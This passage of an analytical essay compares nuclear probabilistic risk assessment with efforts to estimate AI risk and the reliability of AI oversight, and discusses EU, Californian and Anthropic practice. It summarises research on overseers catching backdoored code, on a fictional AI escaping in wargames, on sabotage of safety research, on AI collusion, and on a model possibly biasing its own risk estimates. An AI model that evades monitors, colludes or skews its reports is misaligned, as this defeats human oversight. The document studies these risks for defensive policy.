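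Box-ticking is a risk with any pass-or-fail test. Ferrante and colleagues warn that reviewers can miss weaknesses if they treat a component that meets the design rules as one that never fails. Sorensen and colleagues give the example of an accident in which reactor water escapes through a connected system. Reviewers had checked the parts against the rules without examining how the parts affected one another, and nobody identified the accident as a significant danger until analysts used PRA to study the whole plant.

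Vague wording can also turn a safety review into an argument about language. At the 2000 meeting, NRC staff explained that the Yucca Mountain site must not "wholly depend" on any single barrier. Apostolakis and Garrick worried that this would discourage a barrier good enough to meet the safety goal by itself. Bernero wanted to replace "wholly" with "unduly", while Budnitz accepted the original wording because it allowed two barriers that were each sufficient. A rule for AI oversight that prohibited "undue reliance on the developer" would be open to the same argument.

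The last objection is that interested parties can manipulate a qualitative judgment as easily as a number, because its terms are flexible. *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* (Drouin, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) found that NRC documents had never described the concept consistently and that authors had used it to suit their purposes. The letter from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards lists changes that appeals to defense in depth had delayed, including new limits on leaks from steam generator tubes and requirements for digital control systems. Murley feared misuse in the other direction and warned that "risk-informed" regulation must not become a code word for deregulation. The NRC later explained that Davis-Besse had satisfied defense in depth, which shows that an agency can also adjust a qualitative verdict after the fact.

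Preckshot's method includes some protection against this. The reviewer should count a wide range of failures as credible, and should list every weakness before anyone decides whether to fix it. Managers can leave a weakness unfixed, but they have to document why. The protection depends on who writes the list, because a developer that chose its own reviewer could arrange for a short one, just as it could choose a low value for β.

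### Rules that combine layers and numbers

A regulator can amend a qualitative rule to allow risk calculations, as the NRC did with its policy on digital control systems. The 1993 policy required a plant to have a diverse backup for any safety function that a shared software failure could disable, however unlikely that failure was. The backup could be a different automatic system, or an operator who had enough time and information to act. In August 2022 the agency's staff asked the commissioners to allow risk-based alternatives, and the commissioners agreed in May 2023.

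Applicants must still look for shared digital failures and analyze each one. According to the NRC's review guidance, they can now address a failure by providing a diverse backup, showing that other measures prevent the failure or limit its effects, or showing that it adds too little to the plant's risk to matter. The diverse backup is still required if the failure is significant and the other measures are unproven. The control room must also have independent manual controls for the most important safety functions, unless the applicant shows that a different design is equally safe.

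This policy resembles the 1999 compromise, with a few fixed protections and a risk calculation used to decide the rest. Its weakness is that it lets a risk estimate replace diversity where such estimates are least reliable. The same guidance states that traditional design analysis can't predict how likely these failures are, and that some PRA models leave out details of the digital equipment or its connections to other systems. It therefore tells reviewers to check safety margins and the five principles used at Davis-Besse as well as the calculated risk.

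An applicant can sometimes avoid the uncertain estimate by assuming that the software will fail whenever the plant needs it. If the calculated risk is still low, the true failure rate makes no difference. A government could similarly ask whether oversight would be adequate if the outside AI evaluator caught nothing. If so, it would not need to estimate the probability that the evaluator misses a problem. If not, it would learn that it depends on that evaluator.

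British regulators combine the approaches differently, by limiting how much reliability anyone may claim. Under their guidelines, no one could claim that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. For redundant equipment, the nuclear inspectorate's 2006 principles generally set the limit at one common-cause failure in 100,000 demands. The inspectorate judged this to be the best figure that data and analysis could support for a simple system. For a complex or novel system, the limit might be one in 10,000 or one in 1,000.

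Suppose two identical pumps each fail once in 1,000 demands. Multiplying the two rates gives one joint failure in a million demands, but under the British limit the owner could claim no better than one in 100,000. A third identical pump would not improve the claim, so an owner who needs a better figure has a reason to add a different kind of protection.

A government could set a similar limit for AI oversight. It might assume that bodies using the same tests will together miss at least 2% of dangers, no matter how many bodies there are. A developer would then get no extra credit for hiring a fourth evaluator to repeat those tests, and would have to support one with different methods or better access. The limit would not guarantee safety, because the government could underestimate how many dangers the bodies would miss.

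## Attempts to assess AI risk and AI oversight

A government would need evidence of how often AI oversight bodies miss dangers before it could limit how much protection they may claim. No real AI oversight body appears to have a published miss rate. The nearest result comes from the experiment in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026). Human auditors caught 51% of sabotaged research at a level of suspicion where they also flagged 31% of honest research.

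Since 2025, researchers have also estimated the harm that AI could do, calculated how often AI overseers would win simulated contests, and scored developers' written safety policies. Most of the results are percentages, which makes them easy to confuse. Other researchers have looked for weaknesses without assigning probabilities.

### Harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks

SaferAI, an AI risk management organization, has made one of the first detailed attempts to adapt PRA to AI misuse. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes its six steps. Analysts first choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack. They then break each scenario into factors they can estimate. Next, they use incident reports and other historical data to estimate each factor as it would be without AI. They then choose AI ability tests relevant to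 each factor. Experts estimate how the factor would change if attackers had an AI model that could complete test tasks up to a given difficulty. Finally, a computer repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges and combines them into a range for total harm.

For cyberattacks, the calculation has four factors:

expected yearly harm = attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

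Suppose 100 groups each launch ten attacks a year, 2% of the attacks succeed, and each success causes $500,000 in damage. The expected harm is $10 million a year. If AI raises each of these four numbers by 50%, the expected harm rises to about $51 million, because 1.5⁴ is about 5. Similarly, an expert who overestimates each number by 50% will overestimate the expected harm about fivefold.

The chance that an attack succeeds is also a product, because the attack has to get through several steps. SaferAI asked experts how likely attackers were to complete each step if they had completed the one before, which avoids assuming that the steps are independent. An analyst could treat the three oversight bodies in the same way. If the first body misses 10% of dangers, the second misses half of those, and the third misses 80% of what the first two missed, all three miss 4%. The analyst would not have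 to estimate β, but would still need evidence for the 50% and the 80%.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine scenarios, ranging from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to espionage by the most capable states. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. The experts then discussed and revised their answers. Because a single scenario could require 50 such estimates from each person, the panel covered only one, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company.

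For the others, SaferAI simulated experts with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model. It gave the model five descriptions of specialists with different backgrounds, and a human expert checked the answers for implausible values. On the scenario the human panel had also covered, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were as much as 70% lower. Because these differences multiplied, the human panel's estimate of how much AI would increase total harm could be more than ten times the simulated one.

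The human experts also differed in how well they allowed for being wrong. Someone whose best guess is far from everyone else's has a reason to give a wider range. For each expert, Murray and colleagues measured the correlation between the width of the expert's ranges and their distance from the group average. The correlations varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts hardly widened their ranges when they disagreed with the rest. Nobody knew the true values, so this was a test of consistency.

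In seven of the nine scenarios, the models estimated that the best AI of October 2025 increased the expected harm. In the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the expected harm fell. The simulated experts attributed the fall to AI tools' potential to mislead or slow down skilled attackers. However, part of the fall came from a change in the range of estimated losses. The original ranges without AI included a small chance of very large losses, which raised the average. The simulated experts often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges that cut off those losses, which lowered the average even where the typical loss had barely changed.

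Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions yet. They published them partly so that experts could see where they disagree, which is harder when they all write only "significant risk". Comparisons within the models were also unclear, because no single factor drove the increase in harm across the scenarios. A defender looking for the most important weakness would find a different one in each.

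The models also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, so they estimate the harm when oversight is absent or has failed to keep a dangerous AI away from attackers. A government that wanted to know how much an evaluator reduces the harm would still have to supply the probability that the evaluator misses a dangerous AI.

### Broad bands and thin evidence

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, consider precise probabilities unsuitable for new or very rare events. Their assessors choose broad bands for likelihood and severity, with each band covering roughly an order of magnitude, and write down the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. A ten-level matrix combines the two ratings. Murray and colleagues give the formula that the framework suggests for likelihood:

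P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

If an assessor can say only that each of these probabilities is between 1% and 10%, the result is anywhere from one in a million to one in 1,000. Reporting that range avoids false precision, but the range may be too wide to settle a decision. For the three oversight bodies, each missing 10% of dangers, an assessor who placed β between 0.01 and 0.1 would report a joint miss probability of about 0.2% to 1.1%. That range would settle the decision for a government with a limit of 2% but not for one with a limit of 0.5%. A range is still an absolute estimate, and the true value can fall outside it.

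Wisakanto's framework also looks for hazards more widely than SaferAI did. Its assessors examine an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge of different fields, what its surroundings allow it to do, and the parts of society it could affect. SaferAI started from 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and attack, and modeled nine scenarios. The wider search is more likely to find a danger like the corrosion that the Davis-Besse analysts left out, but Murray and colleagues think it can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

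In some fields the evidence may not support a number. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) used SaferAI's method to work out limits for cyber and biological risks, but found the evidence on biological risks too thin to support a quantitative floor.

Surveys can cover far more risks but analyze each one much less. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of them, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more if current trends continued. The examples of catastrophe included more than a million deaths and losses of over $100 billion, which are very different outcomes. With what the study called pragmatic mitigations, the experts still put the chance above 5% for all 24.

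Combining the 18 figures into an overall risk requires an estimate of how the risks depend on each other. If each catastrophe had exactly a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If one underlying cause would bring about all 18 or none, the chance would be 10%. Such dependence lowers the chance that at least one danger occurs, but among safeguards it raises the chance that all of them fail together.

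### Success rates of AI overseers in games

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often oversight succeeds. They studied arrangements in which a weaker, trusted AI model supervises a stronger one, and tested models against each other in four games. They rated each model's play with the Elo system from chess, in which the difference between two players' ratings determines their expected results. With G for the overseer's rating in a game and H for its opponent's, the overseer's chance of winning is:

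1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent wins about 9% of the time. But a model that is better in general isn't necessarily better at a particular game. Engels and colleagues therefore fitted lines relating each model's rating in the game to its general ability, for which they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models. From those lines they estimated how often oversight would succeed if the supervised model were 400 points ahead in general ability:

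| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden opponent in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Check a program for hidden functions | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

The result for Debate looks much better than the others partly because a judge who chose a side at random would be right half the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other games.

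The calculation also covers oversight in stages, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a still stronger one. Every stage has to succeed, so Engels and colleagues multiplied the stages' success rates and chose the number of stages that gave the highest overall success rate. They acknowledge that real stages may depend on each other, which could make errors larger or smaller. For example, if the first overseer wrongly trusts a model, that model becomes the overseer at the next stage.

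These figures don't measure how reliable an institution would be. The overseer in each game was an AI model with a narrow task, whereas a government institute has staff who can request records, bring in other experts or delay a decision. The opponents were instructed to act against the overseer, but an institute must also catch dangers that nobody is hiding. In Wargames, a third AI model decided what happened and whether the fictional AI had escaped. Engels and colleagues point out that role-playing an escape is very different from carrying one out. They also chose the 400-point gap, and oversight success generally fell as the gap grew. The games don't show whether an institution would do better or worse than these models.

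The games are more useful for comparing methods of oversight. In Debate, models with greater general ability were better judges but not more successful debaters. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped the supervised model more than the overseer. Engels and colleagues conclude that designers should look for tasks that favor the overseer from the start and in which greater ability helps the overseer more than the supervised model. A government choosing between two ways of using AI to check AI could test for both properties without accepting any of the four percentages.

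Engels and colleagues hope that more realistic tests will eventually give the probability that people lose control of a superintelligent AI system. They call this probability the Compton constant, after a story about the physicist Arthur Compton that they describe as apocryphal. In the story, Compton and colleagues estimated before the first nuclear test in 1945 that the chance of the explosion igniting the atmosphere was below three in 100,000, and Compton supported the test because of that estimate.

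They also extend the idea to repeated risks. If p is the chance of losing control on each occasion, and the occasions are independent, the chance of still having control after n of them is (1−p)ⁿ. At p = 1%, this falls to 50% after 69 occasions, which is less than six years at one occasion a month. Reducing either p to 0.1% or the frequency to about one occasion every ten months would extend that to about 58 years. A government could therefore lower the risk by approving fewer dangerous systems, even if it could not improve the checks on each one.

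Published opinions about the Compton constant vary widely. Engels and colleagues cite the AI scientist Yann LeCun, who considers the probability negligible, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who puts it at 10% to 20%. PC Gamer reports that Max Tegmark, a physicist who worked on the games study, has put the likelihood that a highly advanced AI would threaten humanity at 90%. The failure rates in Backdoor Code and Wargames are close to that figure, but they can't justify it, for the same reasons that they can't describe an institution.

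Tegmark wants companies to calculate the constant themselves, and says it is "not enough to say 'we feel good about it'". PC Gamer reports that he hopes a standard method shared by several companies would create political pressure to comply. A common method would make it harder for a company to pick convenient assumptions, but people could still misuse the result, as they did with the Reactor Safety Study.

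### Scores for safety policies

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded 12 AI developers' policies for managing catastrophic risks. The graders, who all did the work at SaferAI, used 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave each policy one of seven scores on each criterion, from 0% if it did not mention the subject to 100% if it met the highest standard. A partial treatment with few details received 25%, and a decent treatment with important gaps received 50%. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

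The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analyzing them, reducing them, and governing the whole process. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, which is the average of its scores for the four groups (26%, 21%, 41% and 49%). Cohere had the lowest, 8%, and the median was 18%. A developer that copied the best existing policy on every criterion would have scored 54%.

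A score of 34% means that a policy earned about a third of the available points. It doesn't mean that the developer prevents a third of disasters or has a 66% chance of causing one, because the scores don't measure the probability of any event. Doubling a score would not necessarily halve the risk, either. The graders checked only whether a policy described a process, not whether the process was any good, so a developer could earn points for setting a danger threshold that was too high to detect any danger.

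The averaging creates another difference, because a policy that scored 100% in three groups and 0% in the fourth would get 75%, the same as one that scored 75% in all four. But a developer that manages every risk it knows about and never looks for new ones could still miss a disaster. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) proposes grading the independence of AI audits on three properties and using the lowest grade as the overall grade, so a strong result on one property can't make up for a poor result on another. It also draws on the beta factor, and argues that AI systems built on the same underlying model share causes of failure from the start.

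Graders' choices affect the rankings too. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, which also considered what the companies did outside their written policies, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped write the policy of G42, which came third with 24%. They published the quotations and reasons behind all 780 scores, so readers can check them for favoritism.

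Those details are more useful than the averages. For example, seven of the 12 policies scored 0% on internal audit, and every developer scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Without a stated limit, even an accurate estimate of harm would not show whether the developer should stop. The policies can also change quickly. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the version that the graders had read.

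### Safety techniques that fail together

Dung and Mai also compare their ten safety techniques, which each fail 10% of the time, with a single technique that fails 1% of the time. The ten together are vastly safer if their failures are independent, but if they always fail together, the single technique is ten times safer.

Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique if it fails for different reasons than the techniques already in use. Suppose the current technique fails 10% of the time. Adding a second that fails 5% of the time, but only when the first also fails, reduces the joint failure rate to 5%. Adding one that fails 30% of the time, independently of the first, reduces it to 3%.

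Dung and Mai's table of seven techniques and seven conditions shows which techniques share vulnerabilities. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training favors the kinds they prefer. They judge this technique vulnerable to five of the seven conditions. Two related techniques, one that uses ratings from AI and one in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, are each vulnerable to the same five and to collusion between AI systems. Using all three would therefore add little protection over using one. By contrast, debate between AI systems and direct changes to a model's internal representations share only one definite vulnerability, which is that a model may behave well in training but apply what it learned dangerously elsewhere.

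The table contains no probabilities, so readers can't use it to estimate how safe any combination of techniques is, but it can show which shared weakness most needs research. Dung and Mai single out dangerous generalization from training, which six of the seven techniques are vulnerable to.

Judgments like these can also be inconsistent. In iterated amplification, a person breaks a hard task into parts for weaker AI systems to solve. Dung and Mai mark this technique as safe from deception and collusion in their table, but write in the text that it may be prone to both. It is vulnerable to two of the seven conditions if the table is right and four if the text is right. They call their analysis exploratory and expect later evidence to change it.

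### Tasks with no named owner

An oversight arrangement can also fail because nobody has the job of acting. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) examined how a typical developer might oversee AI agents that write and change its own code. They considered estimating probabilities but decided against it because there was no accepted way to break a loss of control into steps, no catastrophic case to learn from, and no mature test of a model's inclination to misbehave. SaferAI's methodology paper had presented its approach as applicable to loss of control. Jakub Kryś of SaferAI worked on both the cyber models and the systems-thinking study, so the difference reflects what the evidence allows in each field, not simply a disagreement between two groups.

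In their systems-thinking study, Carlucci and colleagues treat safety as a matter of control. For each important action, someone must have the authority to take it, a way to learn that it is necessary, and enough time for it to work. The researchers used developers' published policies and relevant laws to model who controls what, and found about 50 gaps or inconsistencies in those documents.

The documents named no person or body to carry out four tasks: maintaining the rules on access, assessing catastrophic risk and producing quarterly summaries, pausing or restricting an AI system, and reporting incidents. They also named someone who could widen a system's use but nobody who could narrow it. They were much more specific about technical safeguards, such as monitoring and restricted computing environments, than about who wrote and updated the rules those safeguards enforced.

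Developers may have assigned these tasks internally without saying so, and Carlucci and colleagues don't claim otherwise. But an outside reviewer can't give credit for a power to pause a system without knowing who holds it. The finding gives a government a specific question to ask, which a low percentage score would not. The same problem can arise among several oversight bodies. If each of three expects another to order a pause, all three may detect a danger and still fail to stop it.

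The study used two further methods to look for problems that arise even when every safeguard exists. One examined whether an action could come too late, for example if an AI agent can make many changes before a monitor raises an alarm. The other examined how ordinary working habits can gradually weaken safeguards. A fault tree whose parts either work or fail would represent this decline poorly. However, Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts to draw different control structures and find different hazards from the same documents. The methods let others see and challenge the analysts' judgments, but a government can't use them to determine which gap is most dangerous.

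### Scenarios priced by underwriters

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that catastrophic AI risk is hard to estimate mainly because analysts haven't thought of many of the events they would need to assign probabilities to. They propose that one team write detailed accounts of possible catastrophes, and that insurance underwriters then estimate the probability of each one and the losses it would cause. Decision-makers would combine the results, and the process would repeat.

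The idea comes from a US government program on terrorism insurance, which has asked insurers to estimate their losses from a detailed imaginary attack on Atlanta. The arithmetic is the same as for ordinary insurance. An event that underwriters expect once in 200 years, with an average loss of $50 billion, adds $250 million a year to the expected loss.

Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and the underwriters to work independently. One advantage is that people who have spent weeks making a story convincing don't then judge how probable it is. Carpenter and colleagues also expect the process to calm excessive fears, because an underwriter can check a detailed story for weak steps, which is hard to do with a vague warning.

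They support the proposal with a mathematical model that divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those people have imagined, and those nobody has yet thought of. Writing scenarios moves events out of the last group, and under the model's assumptions this produces better estimates than relying on past events alone. For a new technology, that baseline is easy to improve on, because a method based only on past events gives no weight to anything that hasn't happened.

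The proposal addresses the kind of omission that undermined the Davis-Besse calculation. Someone asked to imagine how a reactor lid might fail could have suggested corrosion even though the experts had dismissed it. But while underwriters can price car accidents from long records, they would have to rely on judgment to estimate the probability of a new kind of AI disaster, much as SaferAI's experts did. Every added detail also makes a scenario less probable, so the price for one detailed scenario could be low even if the total risk from the many other ways a similar disaster could happen is high.

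### Disagreements over validation

There is no record of disasters against which to check any of these methods. Jackson and colleagues describe a workshop where 22 experts could not agree on what evidence would be good enough instead. A risk model can't be shown to be accurate until it is compared with real outcomes, but waiting for catastrophes would defeat its purpose. Even in cybersecurity, which has many real incidents, sources give very different figures for damage and often don't record whether AI played a part. As attackers come to use AI routinely, current attacks made without AI will also become harder to find and use as a baseline.

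Participants suggested checking parts of a risk model. For example, researchers could have some novices work with an AI system and others without one, then compare the difference between the groups with the model's prediction for that step of an attack. Analysts could also vary the model's inputs to see whether the main conclusions change. This can show that a result is fragile, but a stable result can still be wrong if every version of the model omits the same danger.

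Murray and colleagues ran a small test of their own reviewing process. They gave one cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities to check, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons for them. The expert objected to all three. This is some evidence that expert review catches bad inputs, but the test involved one person and doesn't show that the other nine probabilities were right.

Participants also disagreed about how detailed a model should be. More detail can represent an attack more faithfully, but requires more estimates and more assumptions about how they depend on each other. Increasing the number of uncertain inputs from five to ten raises the number of pairs that might be related from ten to 45. Jackson and colleagues report that most current models assume independence, which is rarely justified. Some participants feared that extra detail would give a false sense of accuracy.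 The same problem affects assessments of oversight, since going from three oversight bodies to six raises the number of pairs from three to 15.

Workshop participants also disagreed about using AI models to simulate experts. Human experts who understand both AI and a field such as biology are scarce and expensive, so many participants wanted to find out whether AI models could replace or assist these experts. Others worried that the method was new and unproven. Having an AI model estimate the dangers of models like itself also risks circular reasoning, and a more capable model might deliberately bias its answers. Policymakers may distrust such estimates even when they are accurate.

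There was more agreement that governments should use several models rather than look for a single correct one. Jackson and colleagues consider agreement between models on the ranking of safeguards useful for setting priorities, even when the models' totals differ, but not for deciding whether a risk is below a fixed limit. Because models cover only some possible scenarios, many of their totals may be closer to a minimum than to a best estimate.

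However, agreement on a ranking isn't guaranteed. In *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026), experts ranked five scenarios by risk differently because they disagreed about how persuasive AI would be. Models can also agree for a bad reason, such as using the same benchmark or the same simulated experts. A government comparing several risk models would therefore have to check whether they could all be wrong for the same reason, just as it would with its oversight bodies.

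Participants also discussed who should do the modeling. Some wanted developers to produce the first version and outside evaluators to challenge it with their own information. Participants were wary of letting one organization both provide services to a developer and audit it. They saw some appeal in an international body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which combines results from many independent models. But they noted that its need for consensus had exposed it to pressure from governments that preferred lower estimates, and AI developers would have similar reasons to want low risk estimates for their own systems.

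## How AI laws and companies use numbers and ratings

AI developers have reasons to prefer low estimates of the risks from their own systems, but the main rules on the most capable models leave much of the estimating to them. At the end of 2026, European and Californian rules both let developers choose their assessment methods, and the European rules also let them give the result in numbers or in words.

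### The European code

The European Union's AI Act places special duties on companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models. A company can show that it meets these duties by following a voluntary code of practice. The code's rules on catastrophic risks are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

The Act presumes that these duties apply to any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The amount of computing is fairly easy to check, but it is only a rough sign of danger. The experts who led the drafting wrote the chapter with 5 to 15 companies in mind, and warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years.

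Companies that sign the code must describe how each risk could lead to harm, then estimate the probability and severity of that harm. The code's examples of acceptable formats are a single word such as "moderate" or "critical", a pair such as "unlikely" with "high" impact, and a range of percentages with a range of losses in euros. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* calls the requirement to estimate risk a major advance, because companies had typically compared test results with capability thresholds without estimating the risk itself. But a company can meet this requirement with the word "unlikely" if its methods are up to date.

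Companies must also say in advance how they will decide whether a risk is acceptable. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes this step as comparing the risk estimates with predefined criteria. Under the code, however, companies must define their risk tiers by what a model can do, and including risk estimates in the tiers is optional. A company must take its estimate into account but can decide how much weight to give it, as NRC managers could at Davis-Besse.

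The decision must include a safety margin that allows for later improvements in the model, tests that failed to reveal its full abilities, and safeguards that someone gets around. The margin must also allow for flaws in the assessment itself, and one of the code's examples is the historical accuracy of similar assessments. This example is the closest the code comes to a miss probability, because a company would have to look back at what earlier assessments had missed. The code does not call for estimates of how often a safety team or an outside evaluator fails.

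The code's rules for overseers are qualitative. In its suggested arrangement, the executive who monitors risk does not also run research or product development. Companies generally have to give some outside evaluators free access, including to the version of a model with the fewest safeguards, and normally can't delay the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days. These rules deal with pressure and access but do little about shared methods. The code even encourages companies to share evaluation methods and infrastructure, which saves money but means that a flaw in a shared test could mislead several companies at once.

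Before releasing a model, a company must send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies its decision and names the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The company must update the report if one of those conditions occurs. This makes its risk judgment easier to challenge later, whether the company wrote "low" or "0.1%". The AI Office needs enough experts to read the reports critically, and the drafters wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 people.

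### California's law and a draft federal bill

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that because companies have most of the technical knowledge, the law relies on them to design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check their claims. The law is also meant to produce evidence for later policy. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

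SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk by the size of the harm. The definition covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The law sets no limit on how likely such an incident may be.

Similar figures appear in a draft federal bill that Anthropic reportedly showed to US lawmakers. According to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), which relies on reporting by Politico, the bill would let the government seek to block a model that posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

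The death threshold in the draft bill determines when the government may go to court. Critics said that the draft let technology companies dictate acceptable body counts, but that reads too much into the threshold, which does not declare 49 deaths acceptable. It would still limit what the government could do under the bill, and Tech Times UK reports no calculation behind it. A legislature can reasonably choose such a figure without a calculation, because how much harm justifies stopping a product is a value judgment.

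A harm threshold still leaves other questions open, and people easily confuse it with the numbers that would answer them:

| Type of number | What it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Which models do the rules cover? | 10²⁵ operations in the AI Act |
| Harm threshold | How bad must the outcome be? | More than 50 people or $1 billion |
| Probability threshold | How likely may that outcome be? | The NRC's 10⁻⁵ per year for added core damage frequency |
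| Reliability estimate | How often does an oversight body miss a danger? | A 10% miss probability for an outside evaluator |

Neither the European code nor SB 53 sets a probability threshold, and the reported draft uses only the words "foreseeable" and "imminent". Suppose one model has a 90% chance of enabling an attack that injures 60 people, and another has a 1% chance of enabling one that kills 100,000. The expected number of victims is 54 for the first and 1,000 for the second. Both attacks exceed the harm threshold, but a judge who took "imminent" to mean "more likely than not" would block only the first model.

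The draft would also depend on how reliable the evaluators were. They would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the findings. An evaluator that found an imminent danger would have 72 hours after completing its assessment to tell the department, which could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model. This design is weak by the single-failure test because if the department decided not to act, no other federal agency could use the bill to suspend the model, even if the evaluator had described the danger clearly.

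In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published about six weeks after the reports of the draft, Anthropic's chief executive proposed legislation that would let the government block models that present "an unacceptable risk to the public", through a well-defined process that avoids arbitrary judgments. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supports this power but doubts that the process can avoid disputed judgments, given the current state of the science of risk assessment. A numerical probability threshold would make the rule clearer, but officials would still have to judge whether a model exceeded it.

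### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic measures what its models can do in percentages but sums up their danger in words. Its August 2026 risk report covered an internal model called Model 2. On a test of how well models could substitute for the company's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for the earlier Claude Mythos 5, according to thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*. For the risk of misalignment in high-stakes situations, meaning that a model acts against its developer's intentions, the overall result was "low". The company's ratings in 2026 covered closely related risks:

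| Date | Models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June | Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 | Very low |
| August | Anthropic's models in general | Low |
| After the August report | Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 | Low |

The February rating came from a report in which Anthropic assessed the risk that a model's own actions would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. By April Anthropic thought the risk had grown but still rated it "very low". The company also disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It did not think these errors posed significant risks with that model, but said the same standard of rigor would be insufficient for more capable models.

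The June rating shows how little a reader can check. The summary of the document on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 first gave the alignment risk as "low", while the body said "very low". Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary on June 25. In August the company deliberately changed its rating from "very low" to "low", which Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The one-word difference that had been a drafting error in June was now an important finding. Authors can mistype numbers too, but if they publish a calculation, readers can repeat it and catch the mistake.

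The August change also combined two things that a reader would want to separate. Anthropic explained that the new rating reflected greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Suppose, for illustration, that a company first puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in 1,000. After an incident it still thinks that figure is probably right, but sees a 10% chance that the true figure is one in 50. The average is then:

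0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.0029

The estimated risk has almost tripled, although the most likely value hasn't changed. Readers who saw both figures would know that better evidence might bring the estimate back down. If they were given only the rating "low", they couldn't tell whether the company had found a more dangerous model or become less sure about the old ones.

Words also make it hard to add up risks. If a developer releases ten models and each has an independent one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 1%. If each model's chance is one in 100, the combined chance is almost 10%. People could reasonably call the risk from each model "low" in both cases, and experiments have found that readers differ widely in how they interpret such words.

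A company that rates its own models can do so in ways that suit its interests. Anthropic picks the scale, applies it to its own models and decides what follows. In 2026 it raised its own rating and published its own errors, which is some evidence of good faith. However, it deployed Claude Fable 5.1 despite the higher rating. That may have been the right decision, but a rating restrains a company only if the company has said beforehand which rating would stop a release.

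Qualitative ratings are therefore open to the main objections to numbers. A word doesn't imply false precision, but it can hide an even wider range, and its author can reinterpret it to fit a new situation. It would also be much harder to show that a rating of "very low" was wrong. Critics could challenge the misleading figures in the 1975 reactor study's summary because they were specific, and the NRC eventually withdrew its endorsement.

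### A six-week delay worth two or three days

In November 2026 Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial". The AI Futures Project calculated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

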